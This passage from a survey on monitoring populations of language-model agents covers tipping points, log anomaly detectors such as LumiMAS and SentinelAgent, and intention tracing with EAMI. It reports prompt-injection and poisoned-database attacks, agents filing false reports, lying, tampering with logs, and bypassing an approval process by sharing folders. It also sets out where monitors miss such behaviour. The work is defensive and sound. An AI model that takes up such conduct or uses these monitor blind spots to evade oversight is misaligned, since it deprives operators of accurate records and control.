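That figure is a poor guide for language-model agents. In the two-name version of their game, Ashery and colleagues found that the share of determined agents needed to change a population's name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had already adopted. The 2% came from a population of 48, so a single agent was enough. One model's populations abandoned the less favoured name without any determined agents.

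De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer a way to calculate the critical mass. They showed an agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. If b is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A, the probability that the agent chooses A is close to

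P(A) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(b + h)]}

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h how much it favours A. The curve fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. With z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, the balance settles where

b = tanh[β(b + h)] + z(s − b)

with s = 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. The population tips when z becomes large enough that the solution it was resting on disappears.

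For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, a population of 50 ordinary agents that has settled on A tips to B once 15 stubborn supporters of B join. If those 15 then leave, the population stays with B, although its members slightly prefer A. Adding six stubborn supporters of A would return it to A.

In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, tipping points clustered around the predicted ones, and in some cases stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the population were enough. The change didn't always last. In populations of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents permanently reversed the majority on how to classify gender, but on renewable energy the population returned to its original view even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left. The researchers' equations imply that a reversal could persist for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5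 Mini.

These agents could all see each other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the naming-game agents into networks of 10,000 and varied the positions of the determined ones. In the network with the largest hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the determined agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A monitor who counts affected agents without knowing their positions could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about how close the population is to tipping.

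Restricting who can meet whom has less consistent effects. When each agent had only four contacts, rather than being able to meet any other agent, the median critical mass for overturning the favoured word fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama.

### When tests on isolated agents fail

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 Llama 3.1 8B agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each agent earned points for matching its partner's choice. To predict how often the agents would dismiss a borderline alert, Magistrali and Shani gave a single agent invented histories of its partners' choices. The prediction was 18 percentage points too high.

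They got better results from the logs of a population working normally, with no adversaries. For each number of dismissals among an agent's last five encounters, they averaged the logged probability that the agent would dismiss the alert next. They used these averages to predict what honest agents would do after two, four or five of the 12 agents had been replaced by adversaries that always dismissed the alert. All three forecasts came within 0.8 percentage points of the result, well inside the allowed error of five points. The test wasn't demanding, though, since a constant guess of 65% would also have stayed within five points.

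For an operator, this suggests running a small trial population before launch and using its logs to correct the single-agent measurements. The trial needs some natural disagreement, because if every agent always makes the same choice, the logs contain no evidence of how agents respond to others that choose differently.

### A danger level that changes with size

Tipping points measured in a small population may not apply to a larger one, even when expressed as percentages. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market in which agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days. Some of the agents promote a pump-and-dump scheme, in which they buy an asset and talk up its price before selling. A run counted as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and, at the same time, prices became severely distorted or trading nearly stopped.

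With 100 agents, the market collapsed in half of the runs when 4.7% were harmful, or about five agents. With 2,000 agents, 2.2% was enough, or 44 agents. The critical share α fell roughly as

α ∝ N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of agents, so a tenfold larger population tips at about 60% of the original share but needs six times as many harmful agents. An operator who tested 100 agents and kept the 4.7% limit for 2,000 would tolerate up to 94 harmful agents, more than twice the number that caused a collapse half the time.

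Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist had no clear effect. The first result follows partly from the definition of a collapse, which required harmful messages to reach much of the population. Language models also controlled only a few of the agents, while the rest followed fixed rules, and the pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues removed the language models. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about scaling up thresholds in general, but its percentages shouldn't be used for a population of language-model agents.

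### A level to watch, without a date

These methods can give a monitor a danger level for a given behaviour in a given population. Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents in a network with hubs and calculates that a bad habit will take over if 6% of them start with it. The monitor can count the agents that show the habit in their logs and raise an alarm at 3%, or sooner if hubs are among them. The margin is needed because small errors in the measured response have their largest effect near the tipping point. The operator must repeat the calculation after changing the model, the prompt or the agents' contacts.

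The calculation doesn't predict when a cascade will start, because it takes the initial number of affected agents as given. The final size of Baumann and Starnini's cascades also doesn't depend on the order in which the agents decide. This makes the calculation simple, but it leaves out how long the cascade takes.

The danger level can depend on how long the operator waits. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated populations of simple agents, without language models, in which a determined minority moved around the network. Given enough time, the minority won in most configurations, so a share of determined agents that looked safe in a short run could tip the population in a longer one. Magistrali and Shani saw something similar when half of their agents were adversaries and the honest ones could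 read each other's reasons. At least three quarters of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row in some runs of 60 rounds, but in none of the four runs of 20 rounds.

A danger level should therefore come with a period, such as "6% within 30 days", and the operator should run the simulations for at least that long. If the predicted tipping point is 60 affected agents and the number rises from 10 to 30, the population is halfway there, but another 30 agents could pick up the habit within an hour or never.

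## Scoring anomalies in agent logs

Counting the agents that show an unwanted behaviour is simple once someone has described it. To find behaviour that nobody has described, monitors usually give each stretch of log an anomaly score, which rises as the stretch looks less like normal logs. The score can only reflect what the log contains, so the operator first has to decide what to record.

### What to record, and what it costs

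| Record | What it can reveal | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between agents | Who could have influenced whom | Storage, exposure of private data |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | What the agents did | Storage, exposure of private data |
| Timings and token use | Loops, stalls, sudden extra effort | Very little |
| Memory writes | Habits an agent carries into later tasks | Storing every version |
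| Reads and writes of shared files | Influence without messages | Many irrelevant events |
| Reasoning traces | Plans, before the agent acts on them | Long texts, not always available |
| Internal activations | Errors that leave no clear sign in the text | Enormous volume, access to the model |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and activations are the numbers it computes internally as it does so. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, computes 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers for every token. Saving them all at two bytes each takes about 262,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the text itself. Saving only one or two scores, calculated from the activations while the model runs, is more practical.

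*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run agent systems, recommends collecting such internal data when operators run open models on their own machines. Customers of closed models usually can't get it. The survey also recommends regular checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's memory and surroundings that let the operator return it to an earlier state.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems cover events inside each agent well but are less consistent about interactions between agents. Few record reasoning or the permissions behind an action. The missing interactions matter most for monitoring a population. If one agent writes a file and another changes its behaviour an hour later, the log is of little use unless it shows that the second agent read the file. Each entry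 should therefore identify the agent, the time, the task, the source of any input, and the versions of the model and prompt.

Most systems in the survey record events from inside the agent's own software. These records include a lot of context, but they cover only what the software reports. Other systems intercept traffic from outside, for example at a gateway between the agents and their tools. They can catch actions that the agent's software leaves out, but it may be unclear which agent acted or what it was trying to do. Few systems combine the two methods.

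An operator can find out which records are worth keeping by removing one type from old logs and checking whether the detector still finds past incidents. But detecting a new kind of incident may require a record that seemed useless before, and nobody can recover what the system never logged. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records that take little storage for every agent for a long time, and the full text for a few weeks.

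### What public posts leave out

An outsider can use the visible posts, comments and votes on Moltbook to measure how often agents post and which phrases spread. The outsider can't see what an agent read before it posted, and so has to guess who influenced whom. Activity outside Moltbook is also hidden. For example, if two hundred agents start recommending the same software package, an outsider can't tell from their posts whether they have installed it.

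Agent teams can also have problems that don't appear in their final outputs. AgentLeak, a study described by Wang, Sun and colleagues, compared teams' final outputs with their internal messages and found that private information can leak between agents even when none of it appears in the output.

### From log to score

Most detectors first cut the log into windows, such as ten minutes of one agent's activity or one task from start to finish. Short windows allow earlier alarms, but a slow change may not stand out in any of them.

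The program then encodes each window as a list of numbers. Some are counts, such as errors or seconds elapsed. The program converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

A common way to score the result is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has trained only on normal logs, it reconstructs those well and tends to do worse on anything else. The score is the average squared error

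score = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where the n values xᵢ describe the window and the values yᵢ are the reconstruction. Suppose there are 35 values and the network normally misses each by 0.1, which gives a score of 0.01. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and one value is off by 2, the score rises to 0.12. If one value is off by only 0.5, the score is 0.017, which could easily pass as normal. Averaging makes small, isolated oddities hard to find.

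The last step is to explain the high score, often by having a language model read the flagged log and describe what seems to have gone wrong and which agent started it.

A log can also look normal when the agent has done the wrong thing. Wang, Pei and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks an agent to reschedule an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log detector may find nothing unusual. To catch the mistake, a detector must compare the order of the calls with the patient's request.

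Wang, Pei and colleagues had agents carry out 96 runs of tasks such as processing refunds, and altered one decision in each of 72 runs. A detector built on a language model read the messages, tool calls, results and snapshots of the system's state, and flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 normal ones. Because the detector could interrupt a run, 87.5% of runs avoided unsafe operations, compared with 50% when repairs started only after a run had failed. Planted mistakes are probably easier to find than unplanned ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in real use. The gain in safety is more informative because some actions cannot be undone.

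### LumiMAS: scoring a team's run

Reading every log with a language model is slow and expensive. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025, presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference) checks every run with small neural networks and uses a language model only on the suspicious ones.

The logging layer of LumiMAS records seven types of event: the start and end of the whole run, the start and end of each agent's task, and every model call, tool use and error. It works with CrewAI and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building agents.

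One autoencoder works on 35 features of each agent's part in the run, including duration, gaps between steps, token use, failed tool calls and how often the agent repeats an action. A second works on embeddings of everything the model wrote. Both process the run in order, so the sequence of events affects the score. A third autoencoder combines the compressed results of the other two.

Solomon and colleagues trained the detectors on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, such as a trip planner or a team that analyses home inspections. Each team had three to five agents. The failures were:

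- made-up answers
- biased answers
- malicious instructions in the user's request
- malicious instructions on a web page
- false information in a database that the agents rely on

Half of the test runs contained a failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for agents running on GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o acting as a judge for comparison:

| Failure | Accuracy, features | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, combined | False alarm rate, combined | Accuracy, GPT-4o judge |
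| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up answers | 76% | 72% | 77% | 12% | 57% |
| Bias | 59% | 61% | 66% | 33% | 91% |
| Malicious request | 71% | 82% | 80% | 24% | 71% |
| Malicious web page | 94% | 91% | 94% | 6% | 55% |
| Poisoned database | 52% | 72% | 48% | 65% | 80% |

Across seven tests, three of which used different malicious requests, the combined detector was right 75% of the time on average. It caught 77% of the failures and flagged 27% of the normal runs. The malicious web page was the easiest to detect because it sent agents from link to link, which changed the features a lot. False information in a database changes what agents write but hardly changes how they work, and adding the features to the text made detection worse. Another version, which merged the text and features before compressing them, raised accuracy on this failure from 48% to 72% but did worse on made-up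 answers and bias.

These results may be optimistic for failures nobody has seen before. Solomon and colleagues trained the networks only on normal runs, but they chose the alarm thresholds using a separate set of runs, half of which contained failures. An operator looking for unknown behaviour has no examples of it to use in setting a threshold.

The detector's main advantage is speed. It took 0.057 seconds per decision on average, while the fastest method based on a language model took 8.4 seconds. With ten agents it took only 0.16 seconds, although that test didn't measure accuracy. The tests used logs of whole runs, so these figures don't show how soon after a fault an alarm would sound.

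A false alarm rate of 27% would overwhelm most operators, so LumiMAS passes flagged runs to a classifier, a language-model agent that reads the log and assigns it to one of the known failures or to "benign". The classifier cut the false alarm rate by about 60% on average. Solomon and colleagues say that it only slightly reduced detection of real failures, but in their results for the combined detector on CrewAI, the share of failures caught fell from 76% to 68%. Classification also took an average of 7 to 13 seconds and about 5,600 to 43,000 tokens, depending on the test.

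The classifier was good at dismissing false alarms, recognising 95% of normal logs, but it often mislabelled attacks as made-up answers. When Solomon and colleagues let it create its own categories, it gave different names to similar cases of bias. Inconsistent names would make it harder for an operator to notice that many alarms have the same cause.

Changing the agents can make the detector useless. When Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to the trip planner, the false alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%, though rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Retraining takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, but it requires normal runs of the new version, and collecting another 2,000 could take much longer.

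### SentinelAgent: checking who did what to whom

A single score gives little information about how a problem moved between agents. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an early design for monitoring agent teams, represents each run as a graph instead. Agents and tools are nodes, and each message or tool call is an edge linking them, with a direction, a time and its content. Before launch, SentinelAgent maps the interactions the system's design allows. During a run, it builds a second graph of the interactions that occur.

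SentinelAgent makes three kinds of check:

- Node checks compare an agent's behaviour with its role, for example whether it uses only the tools it should.
- Edge checks look for hidden instructions in messages or for changes to a task that the sender had no authority to make.
- Path checks compare chains of interactions with a library of risky patterns, because steps that are harmless individually can cause harm in sequence.

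A language model drafts the library of risky patterns from the system's configuration, and security experts correct it. When a chain matches one of these patterns, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks along it at a more sensitive setting. If these checks still find nothing, a human decides.

In one case study, three agents sort, summarise and answer emails. A normal message goes from the inbox to the sorting agent, then to the answering agent, which sends a reply. A malicious email that tricks the answering agent into sending false information takes the same path, so SentinelAgent has to examine the content of the messages and the address on the reply to find the attack.

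He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in this system and in Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. They give no error rates, so the case studies show that the design can work but not how often it does.

Path checks also become harder in larger populations. A team of five has 120 possible chains of four different agents, while a population of 100 has about 94 million, so the library would have to describe roles instead of individual agents. It would also miss any channel that the operator doesn't know about, such as a shared file that agents have started using to pass on advice.

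### Detectors still judge one run at a time

LumiMAS and SentinelAgent can find problems that involve several agents, but they assess one run of one small team at a time, which is typical. Wang, Sun and colleagues found nine studies whose main aim was detecting anomalies in agent logs. Six assessed only whole runs, three could also identify particular agents or actions, and none assessed a population.

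Four of the nine methods work on multi-agent systems, and four can work while the agents are still running. Only LumiMAS and MAStitch do both. MAStitch assesses each agent separately and then combines the results with information about the whole team, which can expose anomalies that cross from one agent to another.

The survey selected papers about the records of agent runs, so it may have missed methods from other fields that work on populations. Still, it suggests that operators can't rely on a standard log detector to detect changes in a population. Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that runs, agents and steps are the wrong units for some problems, because those problems arise in the relations between agents. Wang, Pei and colleagues likewise call for detectors that link faults in individual agents to what happens in the whole system.

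### A rare tool call in 600 agents

Suppose a company runs 600 office agents, each making about 200 tool calls a day. One of the tools shares a folder with people outside the company. Each agent normally uses it about once every 50 days, so about 12 agents use it on a typical day. Then agents start sharing folders to get around a slow approval process, and the practice spreads.

| | Usual day | Day 4 | Day 6 |
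| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tool calls | 120,000 | 119,700 | 120,300 |
| Agents with an abnormal score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most folders shared by one agent | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Folders shared by all agents | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| Different agents sharing a folder | 12 | 27 | 57 |

Every agent looks normal on its own. Even on day 6, more than 90% of them share nothing, and most of the others share one folder, as any agent occasionally does. A detector like LumiMAS's would probably miss the change, because none of its 35 features records which tool an agent used. The text detector might detect it, but one call among 200 would have little effect on the average error.

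The revealing figure is the number of different agents that used the tool that day. If agents act independently, a count with an expected value of E typically varies by about √E, so its distance from normal is

z = (observed − expected) / √expected

On day 4 the score is (27 − 12) / √12 ≈ 4.3, which would be very rare by chance. By day 6 it is 13. The alarm can therefore sound on day 4, when fewer than 5% of the agents have shared a folder that day.

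Counting agents works better here than counting calls. If one faulty agent shared 48 extra folders, the total would also reach 60, but the number of agents would barely change. That case needs only an ordinary check of one agent. Tracking how many agents use a tool for the first time also helps, because it can show a habit spreading while the total is still small.

An operator can keep the same daily counts for every tool, shared file and outside address. These counts take up very little space, and collecting them doesn't require reading any text. If the population grows or shrinks, the operator should divide the counts by the number of active agents.

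The formula is only a starting point, because real agents don't act independently. For example, many may share folders at the end of a quarter, so the spread of counts on comparable past days is a better guide than √E. Among thousands of counts, some will also jump by chance. A real jump could mean that the agents are copying each other, that they all received the same update, or that they are all working for a customer who needs shared folders.

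This method also requires events that the monitor can count. It can count tool calls by name, but when agents express a new plan in different words, the monitor would first have to extract the intention from the text.

### When the records are incomplete or false

Wang, Pei and colleagues warn that monitoring data from agent systems are often unreliable or incomplete. Fixed rules generate most log entries in conventional software, but a language model may have written part of an agent system's log, and that model may be at fault.

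Reasoning traces can also be incomplete, because a model may not write out everything that leads to its actions. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in May 2026 that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Their report for the UK AI Security Institute, *Loss of Oversight*, draws on 25 expert interviews.

A harmful plan in a reasoning trace is a good reason to investigate, but a clean trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Shorter traces can also affect detectors that don't look for plans. When Solomon and colleagues switched their agents from GPT-4o mini to o3-mini, which produced shorter logs, the combined detector's accuracy on made-up answers fell from 77% to 61%. They suspect it fell because the detector had less text to analyse. Accuracy on some other failures improved, so an operator who changes models has to retest the detector on each type of failure.

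Some methods try to reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that this reasoning is inferred and was not in the original record. The operator should label it as inferred, or an investigator may later mistake it for something the agent wrote.

Agents can also make false records, by mistake or deliberately. In the drone simulation described earlier, more than half of one agent's reports were false. Anything an agent writes about its own work, such as a status report or a note in memory, needs checking. An agent with enough access to the machine it runs on might also change or delete the log. He and colleagues assume that agents can't tamper with SentinelAgent or the systems it relies on, so their results don't apply if one does.

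Besides keeping logs out of the agents' reach, operators can number the entries to make gaps visible and compare the agents' records with independent ones, such as a courier's delivery data. In the folder example, the document service can use its own records to count the agents that share folders.

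## Tracing new intentions through a population

In the example of the 600 office agents, the monitor could raise an alarm only after agents had started sharing folders. But an agent that finds the approval process slow may write in its reasoning that it plans to bypass the process before it acts. If 20 agents wrote this on day 2, a monitor reading their reasoning could raise the alarm two days earlier than one counting tool calls.

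Tracing a single agent's intentions may give very little warning, because models often write a plan seconds before acting on it. Tracing them across a population can give more, because harm to the whole system usually requires many agents, and some of them may hold an intention for days before they get a chance to act. Intentions can also connect actions that look unrelated in counts of each action. For example, one agent might share a folder, another email a file and a third copy a file to a public page, all to avoid waiting for approval.

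*A Framework for Analyzing Abnormal Emergence in Service Ecosystems* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents EAMI (Emergence Analysis based on Multi-Agent Intention), a method for tracing intentions. It is designed to explain collective behaviour in simulations, which is easier than detecting it early.

### How EAMI works

When an agent faces a decision, EAMI first has a language model, called the inspector, generate two trains of thought for the agent from its memory and current situation. The inspector is prompted to make the calculating one completely rational, with more mathematics and no regard for personality, and to base the instinctive one mainly on the agent's character, without calculation. For a delivery rider, the calculating thought might be "The centre pays more per hour" and the instinctive one "Everyone else is earning more than me".

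An analysis model then compares both thoughts with the agent's memory to check whether they contain an intention the agent did not have before. If so, EAMI adds them to a list for the whole population. An intention that is already common still counts as new when another agent adopts it, so researchers can follow its spread.

Agents can express the same intention in different words, so EAMI converts each entry into an embedding and measures how similar the entries are. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

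similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose four riders each have one new intention, and that an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much the intention is about busy places and one for how much it is about copying others. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings.)

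| Intention | Embedding | Similarity to A | to B | to C | to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Go where the orders are | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B. Head for the busy streets | (5, 1) | 0.98 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C. Copy the top earners | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| D. Ride where the top earners ride | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |

EAMI uses these similarities to sort the intentions into k groups with the k-means algorithm. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each intention to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. With k = 2, the best grouping puts A with B and C with D, so two riders seem to be imitating others. With k = 3, D gets its own group, and only one rider seems to be imitating another.

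Finally, EAMI draws a diagram that shows when each group of intentions first appeared, which agent had it first and which agents it reached next.

### A hundred delivery riders

Shen and colleagues tested EAMI on a simulated food delivery platform with 100 riders, all running on a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The riders chose their working hours and which orders to accept, while the merchants, customers, platform and government followed fixed rules. The simulation ran for 3,600 steps, representing 30 days. The simulated riders' hours roughly matched data on 1,320 real riders, although this is weak evidence that their motives were realistic.

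Shen and colleagues studied "involution", competition in which everyone works harder but hardly anyone gains. They measured it by the labour cost per order, which rose from 50 to 67.5 within ten days. Maps showed the riders crowding into a smaller and smaller area over the month.

Using EAMI, Shen and colleagues found five groups of intentions: competing for orders in busy areas, imitating and competing with peers, avoiding traffic, judging whether an order was worth taking, and accepting the platform's assignments. During the first ten days, 34 riders came to believe they could earn more by imitating their peers. Over time, they decided they had to compete for orders in busy areas. Traffic led 30 riders to change their routes. Shen and colleagues concluded that the pursuit of valuable orders and short trips was a major cause of the involution.

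An explanation like this can be more useful to an operator than a map. If riders crowd together because they are copying each other, hiding information about other riders might help. If they are going where the orders are, the operator could pay more for deliveries elsewhere.

But it is unclear how much the riders influenced each other. The sample prompt for choosing working hours includes a rider's rank among the 100 riders for the previous day's distance, earnings and orders, but not what the others did. Many riders could have reacted to their own rank in the same way, which would have looked like imitation.

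Shen and colleagues also removed parts of EAMI to see what each contributed. Without the inspector, the diagram no longer showed "jealousy" or "imitation and competition among peers". Without the analysis model, the diagram showed no changes of intention between days 10 and 25. These results show that both parts affect the diagram, but not that the diagram is correct.

The inspector's result is somewhat worrying because jealousy and imitation appeared only when the inspector asked for the instinctive version of the riders' reasoning, not in their ordinary reasoning. The inspector may have found motives that the riders had left out. Or a model told to think from its character and not to calculate may have produced jealousy that had no effect on any decision. Shen and colleagues could test this by checking whether the instinctive thoughts predict a rider's next choice better than its ordinary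 reasoning does.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the analysis in the Stanford AI Town, Park and colleagues' simulated town, where one agent runs for mayor. The other agents were hesitant at first but became curious as the candidate campaigned, and 70% eventually intended to support the candidate. In the original experiment, described in *Generative Agents* (2023), only eight of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy after two days, so the news must have spread much further in the repeat. The repeat shows that EAMI can run in a second setting, but it does not test whether EAMI can detect harm, because nothing was wrong with the election. They also report no vote that could confirm the 70%.

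### Why the rider experiment doesn't show early detection

Shen and colleagues built their simulation to study involution, chose an index for it, and then looked for intentions that could explain the index's rise. Someone monitoring a new population would not know what to look for, and would have five groups of intentions but no index. None of the five sounds alarming, and going where the orders are is sensible for any single rider.

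The timing is also unclear. During the first ten days, the labour cost rose and the 34 riders turned to imitation. The reported results don't show which came first, so the lead time could be positive, zero or negative. The move to busy areas seems to have come later, after the cost had risen.

EAMI had no healthy population for comparison, so its false alarm rate is unknown. K-means always produces the requested number of groups, even when nothing unusual is happening. EAMI also clusters the entire set of intentions, but a monitor on day 5 would have only the first five days of them and might get different groups.

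Shen and colleagues don't explain why they used five groups. An analyst can avoid choosing a number by adding categories until further logs yield no new ones. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* and recovered 73–91% of the failure types that human annotators had identified in six collections of agent logs. This could give a monitor a better starting list, but a new collective behaviour may begin after the list seems complete, so the monitor has to keep looking for intentions that don't fit.

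The diagram's arrows need the most caution. EAMI's algorithm records a link when an intention influences another agent, but Shen and colleagues give no rule for deciding when that has happened. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how easy it is to mistake something else for influence. Sixteen agents sat at four tables, paid credits into a shared project at each table and changed tables every period. In some runs, each agent's profile included a sentence such as "You tend to do what the people around you were doing." These agents contributed 1.76 credits more than the usual 5.93. The increase appeared in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave, so generosity spreading from table to table could not have started it.

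The same check would help with the riders. If a rider mentioned imitation before it had any information about what its peers were doing, the intention can't have come from watching them.

### Does a stated intention drive the action?

Reading agents' intentions is useful for early detection only if the intentions help predict what the agents will do. The best evidence that they can comes from Fish and colleagues, whose pricing agents wrote plans for themselves in every period. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and sorted them into 20 groups with k-means, much as EAMI does. They then reset the simulation to earlier points, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence they chose, and compared the agent's next price with the one it had originally set.

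Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge, and sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much. Fish and colleagues also erased the agent's other notes, which may have affected prices too, but the erasure can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The agents were therefore responding at least partly to the stated plan.

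The experiment also shows how a monitor could miss an intention. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. But the sentences about avoiding one had less effect on agents whose original instructions had led to higher prices. Fish and colleagues suggest that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, usually without writing about it.

Monitors can also overestimate how many agents will act. In the original AI Town, one agent invited twelve others to a party and five came. Four of those who stayed away said in interviews that they were interested but had made no plan to go. A monitor that counted interested agents would have predicted at least nine guests.

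*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether private plans reveal broken promises in advance. Groups of five agents played six economic games. In each round, they wrote a private plan, announced what they would do and then acted. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which at least one agent had to volunteer to pay a cost, only 4.5% of the breaches were in the plan, so a monitor reading the plans would have had almost no warning.

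How the monitor extracts intentions can greatly change its results. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compares the stated decisions of poker-playing agents with their actions. When a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the two seemed to disagree in 26% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the agent wrote its decision on a separate line, the figure was 0.7%. The agents often mentioned several options before choosing one, and the program picked the wrong one. EAMI could similarly count a rider as an imitator because it considered copying its peers, even though it rejected the idea. Asking agents to end their reasoning with one line stating what they intend to do would be a simple improvement.

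Sometimes the text may not reveal the intention at all. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied agents instructed to deceive their partners. A simple classifier based on the words in an agent's private reasoning did no better than chance at telling planned lies from sincere promises that random noise had turned into betrayals. A classifier using the model's internal activations separated them perfectly. However, only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, and the activations were taken when the agent declared its choice, which is too late to give much warning.

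Intentions about the distant future are probably the least reliable. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how much money they would send to a partner in up to six rounds of a game. For most combinations of model and partner, the predictions became less accurate the further ahead the models had to predict. This makes early detection harder, because agents are least likely to follow the intentions that would give the most warning.

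The models in that study are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the gap between agents' beliefs and their actions is narrower in frontier models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two possible actions but returned in games with three.

### An experiment that could turn EAMI into a detector

A study of single language models is a good template for the missing experiment. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) evaluated monitors for responses that get stuck repeating themselves. They marked where each repetition began, set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, and measured how often the first alarm came before the repetition.

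Standard scores did not show this difference. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the maximum length almost perfectly distinguished faulty responses from healthy ones, but it could never give advance warning. Monitors that read the model's activations usually gave their first alarm before the repetition on two of the three models, but after it on the third. EAMI might likewise explain a completed simulation very well but be useless while a simulation is still running.

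For the delivery riders, a similar experiment would have five steps:

1. Simulate several hundred months in matched pairs with the same model, riders and starting positions. Change one condition within each pair, such as whether riders see their rank, so that involution develops in some runs and not in others.
2. Define the start of the harm in advance, for example as the first of three days in a row with a labour cost above 60 per order.
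3. Run EAMI day by day, using only the intentions recorded so far. Raise an alarm when any new group of intentions reaches a certain share of the riders, whatever the intention is.
4. Choose that share using some of the healthy runs, so that at most 5% of them raise an alarm. Then keep it fixed and test it on runs that played no part in the choice.
5. Compare the lead time with that of random alarms and of simpler alarms based on the riders' positions and working hours.

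The most important comparison is between the intention alarm and simpler ones, such as the position alarm. If the intention alarm sounds on day 3, the position alarm on day 6 and the harm starts on day 8, reading intentions gives the operator three more days of warning. If both alarms sound on day 6, the operator can save a lot of money by monitoring positions instead. EAMI needs three model calls for each decision, two to generate thoughts and one to make a comparison, so covering only the daily choice of working hours for 100 riders would take about 9,000 calls over a month.

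To show that the method isn't limited to involution, other researchers should also plant different harmful patterns without telling the people who run the detector what they are.

If the intention alarm comes first, Fish and colleagues' method of replacing plans could show whether the intention causes the harm. Researchers would add the intention to some riders' memories and check whether involution starts earlier than in otherwise identical runs. If the timing doesn't change, the intention can still serve as a warning sign, but discouraging it won't prevent the harm.

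## Monitoring drift of the whole population with control charts

Tracing intentions requires access to an agent's reasoning or memory, which a monitor may not have. A monitor who can only talk to the agents can still ask them all the same questions at regular intervals and check whether the answers change. The monitor doesn't have to guess beforehand which behaviour will spread. But agents that learn from their surroundings can be expected to change some of their answers, so the monitor has to distinguish unusual change from ordinary learning.

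### Comparing answers on two dates

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) introduces a test for whether agents have changed between two dates. Bridgeford and Helm tried it on 99 agents, each imitating a different member of the US Congress. The agents ran on Ministral 8B, a small open model, and received the member's two most relevant tweets with each question. The test covered 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, and at each date the agents could use only tweets posted by then. Every agent answered 100 questions each about public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate, and answered each question 25 times per date. Generating the roughly ten million answers took about 126 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

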